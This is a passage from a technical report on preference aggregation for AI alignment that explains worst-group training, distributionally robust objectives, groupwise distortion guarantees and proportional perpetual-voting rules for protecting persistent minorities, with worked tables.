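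A developer who has promised the 90 percent bound can still use worst-group acceptance to choose among the outputs that meet it. The developer would then pick C over A, raising minority acceptance from zero to 50 percent while lowering majority acceptance by only 5 points.

### How the training loop works

Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss, where the loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. Each group therefore counts in proportion to its share of the data. Worst-group training looks for the model that minimises

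max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

In practice, the developer gives each group a weight and changes the weights during training. Any fixed set of weights gives an ordinary weighted average, and *MPO* (2025) relates this average to the worst-group objective, which results from always using the weights least favourable to the model. The loop has four steps:

1. Compute each group's loss under the current model.
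2. Multiply each group's weight by a factor that grows with its loss, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model to reduce the weighted loss.
4. Repeat.

In the example with three outputs, a group's loss is the share of its members who reject. Let the weights start at the groups' population shares, let the model pick the best output for the current weights, and let the factor be e raised to the power of the loss:

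| Round | Weight on the minority | Output the model picks | Loss in the majority | Loss in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | C | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | C | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 21% | C | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 30% | B | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 28% | B | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 26% | C | 5% | 50% |

B beats C once the minority's weight exceeds 3/11, or about 27 percent. After that the loop keeps switching between the two, and in the long run it picks C in about 18 percent of rounds. A chatbot that mixed B and C in these proportions would have about 83 percent acceptance in both groups, which is slightly better for the worst-off group than B alone. If a single setting must govern everyone, the developer has to settle for B.

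### Two early versions for chatbots

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, showed what happens to a minority when one reward model has to serve everyone. They simulated two groups with different tastes and varied the ratio between them:

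| Majority to minority | Correct predictions for the majority | Correct predictions for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. This doesn't show in overall accuracy, which is about 69 percent at both 1:1 and 10:1 when each group is weighted by its size.

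Chakraborty and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group. In every round, they find the group whose reward model gives the chatbot the lowest average score, and update the chatbot to raise that score. If nobody knows who belongs to which group, an algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the reward models, and repeats. In their tests, the algorithm had sorted everyone correctly after four iterations.

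This way of forming groups suits persistent minorities because the rater studies found that people who share an objection often belong to different demographic groups. But the developer has to decide how many groups to look for, and a minority too small to get its own reward model will end up in a larger group.

The resulting chatbots did better for both groups. For one pair of groups, the minority preferred the new chatbot's replies to the original model's 60 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a chatbot trained with a single reward model on data split 10:1 between the majority and the minority. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the separate reward models seem to have been trained on evenly split data. Compared with a single reward model trained on evenly split data, the same group gained 8, 2 and 3 percentage points in three pairs of groups, and the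 other group gained 1 or 2 points. GPT-4 both simulated the people and judged the replies. With only 50 test prompts, chance alone could easily move a win rate by 7 points.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group objective without a separate reward model. They build on direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. The loss on a comparison is small if training has made the preferred reply more likely relative to the other one. Their algorithm draws one comparison at a time from the pooled data and multiplies the weight of that person's group by

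exp(step size × loss × N/N_g),

where N is the number of comparisons in total and N_g is the number from that group. Small groups come up less often in the draw, and the factor N/N_g makes up for this. Ramesh and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the worst-group loss of the average model is within a constant times 1/√T of the best achievable. The proof needs a convex loss, which holds when training changes only a language model's final layer.

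The test of the method used survey questions that people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan had answered, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. Gemma-2B was trained to prefer each country's most popular answer to another answer picked at random. The model did worst on two of the five countries from the start. The algorithm raised the weights of those two, and the worst-performing country ended up with a lower loss and higher accuracy than under ordinary training.

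If Ramesh and colleagues number the countries in the order they list them, the two worst-served countries were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of all, so a developer who only gave extra weight to small groups would have overlooked it. In simulations with two artificial groups, weighting by size also did worse than the worst-group method when one group's preferences were harder to learn.

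This experiment differs from the example with A, B and C in two ways. The prompt tells the model which country it is answering for, so it can answer differently for each country. And because only the most popular answer in each country counts as correct, people who disagree with most others in their country have no influence.

Both methods also use comparisons between replies for training. These don't show whether anyone accepts a reply, because someone may prefer one reply to another and still reject both.

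### Does reweighting help by itself?

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally difficult. In a more recent test on two small language models, Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, sorted emotional texts into six clusters and changed the mix of clusters between training and testing. On the smaller model, accuracy in the worst cluster was 76.2 percent with ordinary training and 76.8 percent with group weights. On the larger model, it was 83.4 percent with both methods.

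The full method did better, reaching 81.7 percent on the smaller model. It weights the groups, trains on slightly altered prompts, and allows for errors in the recorded preferences. Training on altered prompts alone achieved 80.4 percent, so most of the improvement did not come from weighting the groups.

These clusters group similar texts, not people with similar values. A model may do badly on a cluster because the texts are hard to interpret, and extra weight doesn't make them clearer. When two groups want different replies, as in the choice between B and C, the weights determine which group's preference the model follows. The result is therefore a reason not to expect much from reweighting in general, but it doesn't show that reweighting fails for minorities who disagree with the majority.

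*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) scores each reply relative to the rewards of its own preference group instead of reweighting, so the majority's scoring pattern does not set the standard for everyone.

### Protecting people without naming groups

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) considers a service that doesn't know which groups its users belong to. Users whom it serves badly tend to leave, and the developer retrains the model on data from those who stay. In one simulation, two groups start out equally large and equally well served. Small random differences make one group shrink, ordinary training then favours the other, and after 500 rounds the smaller group has almost disappeared.

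If an acceptance bound counts only current users, the developer can improve its result by losing the minority, because A's acceptance rate would rise from 90 to 100 percent if the developer released A and the minority left.

To protect groups it cannot identify, a developer can minimise the average loss among the worst-off tenth of people, whoever they are. This average is called conditional value at risk. No group that makes up at least a tenth of the population can have a higher average loss, because the worst-off tenth already includes the people with the highest losses. For a worst-off share s, and with L as a person's loss, it equals

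the minimum over c of c + (1/s) × average of max(L − c, 0).

The best c is a cutoff that separates the worst-off share from everyone else. Training can alternate between finding the cutoff and updating the model on the people whose losses are above it. Hashimoto and colleagues use a closely related formula that squares the losses above the cutoff, which gives very large losses even more weight. Their formula is distributionally robust, meaning it optimises for the least favourable distribution in a stated set. They prove that if the set is large enough for the smallest group's share of the population, the resulting score is at least as high as any group's average loss.

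Hashimoto and colleagues tested training for the worst-off group on software that suggests the next word as someone types, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Crowd workers retyped tweets from one of the two dialects, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the software. The researchers then simulated how the user base would change over time. For African-American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would keep using the software from 70 to 85 percent. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. Workers retyped the tweets they were given, whichever dialect they spoke themselves, so the results don't show how satisfied actual speakers of either dialect would be.

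### Average each person's ratings first

Conditional value at risk can detect a persistent minority only if the developer first averages each person's losses over many outputs. On a single output, a person's loss is 1 if they reject it and 0 if they accept it. If 10 percent of people reject the output, they are the worst-off tenth, and their average loss is 1. That average is the same for every output in both of the opening section's tables, whether the rejections are spread evenly or the same ten people reject everything.

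When applied to single ratings, the measure depends only on how many people reject an output. A and B both score 1, because at least 10 percent of people reject each of them. C scores 0.95, because 9.5 percent reject it. A developer who minimises this score therefore picks C, as does one who maximises overall acceptance. This happens because the worst case for yes-or-no losses can consist entirely of errors, a problem Hashimoto and colleagues mention. They also consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and university admissions, because the people it protects may not be those who have historically faced discrimination.

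If the developer uses personal rejection rates instead, the worst-off tenth scores 1 when the same people always reject and 0.1 when the rejections are evenly spread. With only a few ratings per person, chance hides much of this difference. In this table, "evenly spread" means that every person independently rejects each output with a probability of 10 percent:

| Ratings per person | Expected score of the worst-off tenth, rejections evenly spread | Same tenth always rejects |
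|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.155 | 1 |

The share of people counted as worst-off matters too. The two-output test gave the same result for two made-up populations, one in which one person in 19 rejects everything and one in which two people in 11 reject 55 percent of outputs. The worst-off tenth also scores 0.55 in both, but the worst-off twentieth scores 1 in the first and 0.55 in the second. A developer worried about a very small minority should therefore use a smaller share, which requires data from more people.

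*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses conditional value at risk, but to measure the average quality of the worst share of replies that a model might give to a prompt. Raising this average leads to fewer replies that one reward model rates as very bad. If that reward model reflects the majority's taste, the minority may still reject every reply.

### Robust to what?

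Many methods called "robust" guard against problems other than the neglect of a minority. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026), for example, addresses errors in the reward model. A chatbot trained for too long can learn to exploit these errors, so its scores keep rising while its replies get worse. The paper's method minimises the chatbot's worst-case regret over all reward functions within a certain distance of the learned one. Regret is how far the chatbot falls short of the best chatbot for a given reward function.

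On their benchmark, this method achieved a peak quality score of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for a standard method and 0.79 for a robust method that uses the worst-case reward itself. Quality here means the average reward over all users, so a chatbot could be perfectly robust in this sense and still serve the same tenth of users badly every time.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, prepare a model for users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. They optimise for the worst-case distribution of preferences within a fixed distance of that data. This may help a minority if those distributions include some in which it has more weight, but it doesn't guarantee any person or group a particular result.

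Some methods called "robust" reduce the influence of dissenters instead of protecting them. *FGD-Align*, by Pan, Yu and colleagues, combines ratings from several people by first estimating a consensus. The further someone's rating is from the consensus, the less it counts in the next estimate, and a rating that is far enough away gets a weight of zero. Statisticians often use such methods to stop mistakes from distorting an average. Pan and colleagues also try to preserve disagreement by training the model to avoid strong preferences when raters are divided, but their first step still discounts a lone dissenter among people who agree.

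A developer who claims that a system is robust should state what varies in the worst case. The claim concerns persistent minorities only if the weight given to different people or groups varies.

### The levelling-down objection

One way to make two groups equal is to make the better-off group worse off, which helps nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that fairness methods often level down when they require equal performance across groups, and that researchers have failed to justify the harm.

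The worst-group objective is less vulnerable because it doesn't reward equality for its own sake. Suppose the developer could also choose output D, with 50 percent acceptance in both groups. A rule that minimises the gap between groups ranks D above C, even though D is no better for the minority and far worse for the majority. The worst-group rule ranks C and D equally, at 50 percent, so it gives no reason to level down but still allows it. A developer can fix this by breaking ties in favour of the next-worst-off group, which selects C.

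Replacing C with B isn't levelling down, since acceptance in the minority rises by 40 points. The harder objection is that the worst-group rule accepts any cost to the majority for any gain to the minority. Take two further outputs:

| Output | Acceptance in the majority | Acceptance in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| E | 40% | 5% |
| F | 90% | 4% |

The rule picks E over F, giving up 50 points of acceptance in the majority for one point in the minority. Ramesh and colleagues concede that their objective may be too conservative and suggest a compromise between worst-group and average performance, but they leave open how much weight each part should get. If the developer scores each output by the plain average of its overall and worst-group acceptance, B still beats C by 80.5 to 70.25, but F beats E. B beats C as long as worst-group acceptance gets at least a quarter of the weight, while E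 beats F only if it gets about 98 percent.

Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe another family of compromises called power means. To compute one, the developer raises each group's acceptance rate to a power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p becomes more negative it approaches the acceptance rate of the worst-off group. When groups are weighted by size, C scores higher than B with p = −1 (87 to 81), but B scores higher with p = −5 (81 to 74).

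Choosing p is a value judgment, and changing it normally requires retraining the model. Shapira and colleagues make this less demanding by splitting the problem into a series of simpler problems that use only weighted averages. They also propose training a small set of models that covers a wide range of compromises, so that people can compare actual models before choosing a definition of fairness.

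Another solution is to minimise the largest regret, calculated for groups instead of reward functions. A group's regret is the gap between its acceptance of the chosen output and its highest acceptance of any available output. When E and F are the only options, choosing F leaves the minority 1 point short of its best, while choosing E leaves the majority 50 points short, so the rule selects F. When the options are A, B and C, it selects B. A group that rejects nearly everything can no longer dictate the choice when no output would raise its acceptance much.

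Sometimes the worst-off group can gain without any other group losing. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters, split equally into groups that preferred concise, detailed and technical replies. With one reward model for everyone, accuracy in the three groups was 56, 41 and 40 percent. Separate reward models for clusters of similar preferences raised these figures to 64, 69 and 73 percent. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

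This experiment is a counterexample to the claim that closing a gap must hurt someone, but it was an easy case. The single reward model was right only 47 percent of the time overall, worse than a coin toss, so everyone had plenty of room to improve. Gopinadh and colleagues also trained only reward models, not a chatbot. Three reward models can each rank a different reply highest, and a developer who has to release one shared output must still choose among those replies.

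### Noisy groups and very small ones

A group can have a high loss because its members answer carelessly or at random. No model can predict random answers, so the group's loss stays high and its weight keeps growing. With the loss that Ramesh and colleagues use, random answers have an average loss of at least 0.69. If another group's loss is 0.3 and both start with equal weights, the simple loop from the example gives the random group 98 percent of the weight after ten rounds. The model then learns almost nothing from people who answered sincerely.

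Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an adversary could exploit training for the worst-off group by creating data that resembles a badly served minority. They say it is unclear whether any method can protect unknown groups while ignoring bad data. Asking raters the same questions again exposes random answers, but it doesn't help against trolls who coordinate their answers.

Very small groups make training less reliable even when everyone answers carefully. Suppose 20 groups all have a true acceptance rate of 90 percent and the developer has 30 ratings from each. There is a 78 percent chance that at least one group appears to have an acceptance rate of 80 percent or less. The loop would then raise that group's weight because of sampling error. In Jian and Yang's analysis, the guaranteed limit on the trained model's error shrinks only with the fourth root of the smallest group's sample size,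 so halving the limit takes 16 times as much data from that group.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) assumes that groups have some values in common and learns these from everyone's data, rather than separately for each group. In tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, it gave minorities better results than MaxMin-RLHF, especially when they made up a small part of the data. The approach should help least when a minority's objection shares nothing with other groups' views, because their data then contains no information about it.

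A developer can also limit how far each group's weight may move, as Jian and Yang do. This stops a noisy group from dominating the training, but it can stop a real minority from affecting the result. In the example with A, B and C, if the minority's weight starts at 10 percent and can't exceed 20 percent, it never reaches the 27 percent at which B overtakes C.

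## Can outputs be divided among people or over time?

A developer can divide outputs among people if each output affects only the person who receives it. If an output applies to everyone, groups can take turns getting the one they want, but giving a small minority its turns may break the 90 percent acceptance guarantee.

The last section's choice between outputs A, B and C shows how much dividing outputs among people can help. Everyone in the 90 percent majority accepts A, and 90 percent of the minority accept B. If the outputs are private chatbot replies, the developer can send A to the majority and B to the minority, and 99 percent of people accept what they get. With one shared output, the developer can reach at most 90.5 percent acceptance, by choosing C.

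The acceptance bound, read literally, forbids this solution. Only 81 percent of all stakeholders accept B, so B breaks the bound even if nobody in the majority ever sees it. A developer who divides outputs among people should therefore count only whether the person who gets each reply accepts it. But a reply with one recipient has an acceptance rate of 0 or 100 percent, so the developer has to replace the guarantee for each output with one about averages or about each person's own replies.

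### What one policy for everyone costs

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally large groups and two replies. Each group values its favourite reply at 1 and the other at 0. If a chatbot gives everyone the first reply with probability q and the second otherwise, one group gets an average value of q and the other 1 − q. The average over everyone is 1/2, whatever q is. If the chatbot gives each group its favourite, the average is 1.

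Real developers don't observe these values. They usually see only which of two replies a person prefers, and they can lose value by guessing wrongly from these choices. Distortion measures the loss:

distortion for a group = (value of the best single lottery for the group) / (value the group gets from the learned policy).

A lottery here is a fixed set of probabilities for the possible replies. The best lottery for a group is the one a developer who knew everyone's values would choose for it. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would with that lottery, and a distortion of 1.25 means it gets 80 percent as much. Distortion can also be below 1. When each group in the two-group example gets its favourite reply, the distortion for the whole population is 1/2, because the population gets twice as much as it would from the best single lottery.

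Comparisons can hide a minority that cares a great deal. Brodkey and colleagues assume that a person chooses one reply over another with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × difference in value)),

where a higher β means that people choose the reply they value more with greater reliability. Suppose that β is 4 and there are many possible replies. For 17 percent of people, one particular reply is worth 1 and the others nothing. For everyone else, that reply is worth nothing and each of the others 0.1. The minority picks its favourite 98 percent of the time, while the majority picks against it only 60 percent of the time, because it hardly cares. The two effects cancel, so every comparison in the data comes out at 50–50 and nothing shows which reply the minority loves. That reply has an average value of 0.17, about twice as much as any other, but a developer choosing blindly would probably miss it.

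Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang had already worked out how bad this can get when everyone receives the same lottery. Even with unlimited data, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

which is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.07 when it is 4, and 5 when it is 10. Nash learning from human feedback, or NLHF, achieves this limit for the population as a whole. It looks for a lottery that no other lottery beats in head-to-head comparisons across all users. It guarantees nothing to any group within the population.

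### Learning for many groups at once

If groups don't overlap, the developer can train a separate policy for each. But a 30-year-old nurse with children belongs to several groups and can get only one reply at a time. Training a policy for every combination of memberships quickly becomes impractical, because 20 groups can produce over a million combinations.

Brodkey and colleagues solve this with an algorithm they call GLHF, which keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. For a single prompt with a fixed list of possible replies, it works as follows:

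1. A user arrives, and the algorithm mixes the lotteries of all the groups that the user belongs to. Groups with higher weights count for more.
2. The user sees two replies, one drawn from this mix and one picked at random from the rest, and chooses between them.
3. In each of the user's groups, the lottery shifts towards the reply that the user chose.
4. A group's weight rises if its lottery had favoured the chosen reply over the other more strongly than the mix did, and falls if it had favoured it less.
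5. The algorithm saves the policy it had before the comparison and moves on to the next user.

The final policy is the average of all the saved policies. Each person in training makes only one comparison, and new users make none because the policy needs only their group memberships.

Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough users, the distortion limit above holds for every named group, even if the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite reply, that group's distortion approaches 1. The required number of users grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it is large to begin with. With four replies and six groups, the smallest with 10 percent of the population, their formula gives about two million users for a single prompt. That many are needed to guarantee with 95 percent confidence that no single lottery would beat the policy by more than 55 to 45 in any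 group.

Their experiments used far less data, so the results have to speak for themselves. In the main one, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. The researchers turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison for training and used the ratings of people left out of training to measure value. The six groups were everyone together and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second experiment, a language model played different personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table shows the average distortion in the worst-off group:

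| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone as one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With GLHF, the worst-off group of coffee drinkers got about 93 percent of what its best lottery would have given it, compared with about 89 percent when coffees were served at random and 78 percent under NLHF. NLHF and the other method that ignored groups raised the average for the whole population but left several groups worse off than random service would have. Most of GLHF's advantage over NLHF in this study therefore came from avoiding that harm, since knowing the groups improved only slightly on random service. In the second study the gain over random service was much larger, partly because two of the six answers were false and hardly anyone preferred them.

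Brodkey and colleagues also chose the groups after looking at a reserved part of the data, and included some whose tastes differed from the average. A developer who picks less informative groups should expect weaker results, and in the safety ratings, demographic groups weren't very informative. Like a group certificate, the guarantee doesn't protect a persistent minority within a group.

### Several reward models without named groups

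*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no list of groups. It trains several reward models and gives each a weight. If 70 percent of annotators prefer one reply to another, models with 70 percent of the total weight should prefer it too. The first model learns from these vote shares, and each later model learns from the remaining error. On four datasets, two to four models together matched the votes on new prompts better than any single model could, even one that always sided with the majority.

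Halpern and colleagues suggest training a chatbot on each reward model. The developer can then show users several replies side by side, pick a chatbot at random for each reply, or let users choose a chatbot themselves. Letting users choose divides outputs among them without demographic data.

This method learns only from the share of votes on each pair of replies, so it can't detect whether the same people keep dissenting. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of people could produce the same shares.

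The other weakness comes from a result they present as an advantage. To keep out extreme views, a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, and they prove that the remaining models can still match the votes fairly well. Suppose that 10 percent of annotators disagree with the other 90 percent about every pair. A model of the minority's taste disagrees with annotators nine times as often as a model of the majority's, so it can count as an outlier. Removing it changes the predicted vote from 90–10 to 100–0, a squared error of only 0.01, so the developer could remove the whole persistent minority with little loss of measured accuracy.

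In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) goes further and gives each person a reward model. Each model is a weighted mix of a few reward functions that everyone shares, so adding a person means estimating only a few weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough. When the system must produce one reply for everyone, the personal models act as a jury that ranks the candidate replies and votes. People can inspect and debate such a vote more easily than the workings of a single reward model. But if the same 90 percent of the jury always agrees, most voting rules let it outvote the other 10 percent every time.

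### When people can't have separate outputs

GLHF requires information about each user's groups both during and after training. Chatbots with user accounts can draw on settings, custom instructions and memory, but a public website with anonymous visitors can't. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* also relies on known groups or on clusters of similar users. In one of its tests, the method raised a model's accuracy from 63.8 to 65.8 percent at picking which of four films a user would watch next.

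Wrong guesses hurt the people the division is supposed to help. In the example with A and B, suppose the system mistakes a fifth of the minority for the majority and sends them A, which they all reject. Acceptance in the minority then drops from 90 to 72 percent. The developer could ask people directly, but someone whose objections come from their religion or health may not want to say so.

Dividing outputs among people also requires that each output affect only the person who receives it. A reply that helps someone harass a neighbour may be acceptable to the person who asked for it. In the opening section's chatbot example, the safety team and the regulator objected to replies that other people would receive, so tailoring their own replies wouldn't satisfy them. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested questions a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than a reply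 that mirrors people's opinions.

Some outputs can't be divided among people. If a town council uses an AI system to summarise a public consultation, residents need a common text to argue about, so a different summary for each of them wouldn't work. An online forum can let people filter what they see, but it still needs one rule on which posts to delete. For outputs like these, the developer can divide influence only across many decisions.

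### Drawing lots

The simplest way to divide influence is by chance. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two groups that are almost the same size and want different outputs. Standard RLHF and NLHF both choose the slightly larger group's output every time. If a few people change sides, both methods switch to always choosing the other output.

A lottery could instead give each group's favourite a probability equal to the group's share of the population. With more than two options, pairwise comparisons don't always reveal these shares. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares fit the data and choose a lottery that gives every group's favourite at least some fraction of its proportional probability. They also limit what a group can gain by lying about its preferences, and no group can make its favourite certain unless the group includes everyone.

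Lotteries leave a lot to luck when there are few decisions. A group with a 10 percent chance of winning each decision has a 35 percent chance of losing all of the first ten. A rule that tracks past results can avoid this.

### How past losers gain influence

Perpetual voting is the study of such rules. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, describe a fixed group of people who make repeated decisions, such as colleagues who regularly schedule meetings. In each round, people say which options they accept, and the rule picks one without knowing what will come up later. Many of the rules give people less weight after they win or more weight after they lose. The usual aim is proportionality, so that a group with 10 percent of the people decides about 10 percent of the rounds.

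One of these rules adapts a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing the Swedish parliament. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, call it Sequential Phragmén. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which its supporters have to carry:

1. Everyone starts with a load of zero.
2. For each option, the rule spreads one more unit over the people who accept it, as evenly as their existing loads allow. People who already carry a lot may get no more.
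3. The rule picks the option that leaves its load-bearers with the lowest load.
4. Those people keep their new loads, and the next round begins.

Suppose that a bloc of 90 people and a bloc of 10 want opposite things in every round, and that the larger bloc wins ties. The numbers in the middle columns are the load that each member of a bloc would carry after winning that round:

| Round | Load if the 90 win | Load if the 10 win | Winner |
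|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/90 = 0.011 | 1/10 = 0.1 | The 90 |
| 2 | 2/90 = 0.022 | 0.1 | The 90 |
| 9 | 9/90 = 0.1 | 0.1 | The 90 |
| 10 | 10/90 = 0.111 | 0.1 | The 10 |
| 11 | 0.111 | 2/10 = 0.2 | The 90 |
| 20 | 19/90 = 0.211 | 0.2 | The 10 |

The smaller bloc wins every tenth round. Nobody had to tell the rule that there were two blocs or how large they were.

### A hundred rounds with opposed blocs

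After 100 rounds, the difference between taking turns and always following the majority looks like this:

| | Majority always wins | Blocs take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that 90% accept | 100 | 90 |
| Outputs that 10% accept | 0 | 10 |
| Average acceptance rate | 90% | 82% |
| Acceptance by each majority member | 100% | 90% |
| Acceptance by each minority member | 0% | 10% |

Taking turns breaks the acceptance bound ten times. When the blocs disagree about everything, any output that the minority accepts has an acceptance rate of only 10 percent, so a developer cannot both keep the bound and give the minority a proportional share, whatever rule it uses. The opening section's per-person promise still holds, because 90 of the 100 people accept 90 of the 100 outputs.

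Each turn given to the minority gains ten acceptances and loses 90. The minority's members still reject 90 percent of outputs, so they remain a persistent minority. Proportionality offers very little to even smaller groups. *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting* (Gafni and Golan, 2024) studies guarantees for individuals in yes-or-no decisions, and under its guarantees a lone dissenter among 100 people is entitled to one decision in 100.

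Taking turns works much better for large minorities than for small ones. Gafni and Golan imagine a parliament in which the same 51 members outvote the same 49 on practically everything. With proportional turns, the 49 would go from winning nothing to winning 49 percent of the votes, and average acceptance would fall only from 51 to about 50 percent. But a parliament so evenly divided would never meet a 90 percent bound.

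### When turns cost almost nothing

Opposed blocs are the extreme case, but sometimes a person loses every time even though the developer could easily avoid it. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, prove that choosing the most widely accepted option can leave one person dissatisfied in every round, even if no two people conflict more than once.

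For example, 201 people face two options in each of 100 rounds. Alice always accepts only the first option. In each round, a different pair of people accepts only the second option, and everyone else accepts both. The second option wins every round by 200 acceptances to 199, so Alice loses 100 times. If the developer always chose the first option, Alice would never lose and each of the others would lose once. At least 99 percent of people accept each option in every round, so the bound would hold either way.

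Kozachinskiy and colleagues propose a rule that finds this solution. It multiplies a person's weight by a fixed factor after each loss and picks the option that adds the least to the total weight. With a factor of 1.1, Alice's weight after eight losses is 2.14, more than the combined weight of the two people on the other side, so Alice wins every round from then on.

They show more generally that if conflicts are rare compared with the number of rounds, some rule can keep everyone's share of losses close to zero in the long run. If two people always want opposite things, no rule can do this, because one of them must lose at least half the time. Before giving up the bound, a developer should check whether a minority accepts any of the outputs that meet it. If so, the developer can alternate among only those outputs.

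Real disagreements may often allow wins to be shared more evenly across decisions. Chandak and colleagues applied several voting rules to ballots from recent elections in California and Colorado, treating each office or ballot question as one round. One proportional rule spread wins much more evenly among voters than the usual method of choosing the option with the most votes in each contest, and the average number of wins per voter hardly changed.

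They also tested decisions by AI models, using data from an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. For each of 197 countries, they trained a model to predict its people's choices. The models then voted on 100 decisions picked to cause disagreement. A single model trained on equal amounts of data from every country chose the option with the most votes 84 percent of the time. The proportional rules spread wins more evenly among countries. Balanced training data therefore didn't give minority views a proportional share of the decisions.

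### What the rules can and can't guarantee

The strength of a proportional guarantee depends on how much information about future rounds the rule uses. The table shows what three rules guarantee to any group of 10 people in 100 over 100 rounds. Members of a group agree in a round if there is some option that they all accept.

| Rule | Must know in advance | If the group agrees in all 100 rounds | If it agrees in 50 rounds |
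|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | At least one member accepts each of 10 outputs | At least one member accepts each of 5 outputs |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of rounds | Some member accepts at least 10 outputs | Nothing in general |
| Proportional Approval Voting | Everyone's views in every round | Some member accepts at least 10 outputs | Some member accepts at least 5 outputs |

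Sequential Phragmén can meet its guarantee to a group by satisfying a different member each time. This makes no difference to a bloc whose members always want the same thing, but it weakens the guarantee for groups whose members sometimes disagree. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, six of ten voters accept the same option in all ten rounds, but the rule never picks it, and each of the six accepts only five of the outputs.

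A developer normally has to choose outputs as requests come in. Elkind and colleagues proved that no rule working this way can provide everything that Proportional Approval Voting does. Chandak and colleagues show that sometimes no rule can meet a slightly stronger version of the Phragmén guarantee that covers slightly smaller groups.

Guarantees for individuals are even harder to provide. Gafni and Golan study a guarantee that gives people more than a proportional share when they partly agree with others, but prove that no rule can provide it for seven or more people without seeing future decisions. Another approach limits dry spells, which are runs of rounds in which a person accepts none of the outputs. Lackner and Maly prove that under the Phragmén rule, a dry spell among n people is always shorter than 2n − 1 rounds. For 100 people, that still allows a dry spell of 198 rounds. Letting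 people take turns as dictator guarantees everyone an output they accept within n rounds, but it can produce outputs that only one person accepts.

All proportional rules also reward some kinds of lying. Under the Phragmén rule, members of the majority can pretend to reject an output that will win anyway. They then carry none of its load and have more influence later.

The rules also need everyone's views in every round, which is unrealistic for a busy system. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) found that absences led to longer dry spells and less proportional results. When AI delegates trained on people's earlier votes stood in for them, most fairness measures returned to about the level of full participation. This depends on how well the delegates predict people's votes, so a developer should check their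 accuracy separately for people who often dissent.

### Unequal stakes

Most of these rules count every round equally, so a minority could get its ten turns on a website's colour scheme and lose every decision about whether the site works with a screen reader. Its acceptance would rise from 0 to 10 percent, as in the table, but its members would have gained almost nothing they cared about.

Groups can partly correct for this by saving their turns. Suppose that the bloc of 10 accepts nothing in the first 54 rounds because the outputs are trivial. Under the Phragmén rule, its members then have no load, while each of the 90 has a load of 0.6. If the important decisions begin in round 55, the bloc of 10 wins six in a row. But this works only if its members know roughly what is coming, coordinate, and report that they reject outputs they don't mind.

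Another option, which Chandak and colleagues mention as an extension, is to give important decisions more weight. Like weighted acceptance, this gives people a reason to exaggerate.

### Outputs that should not be traded

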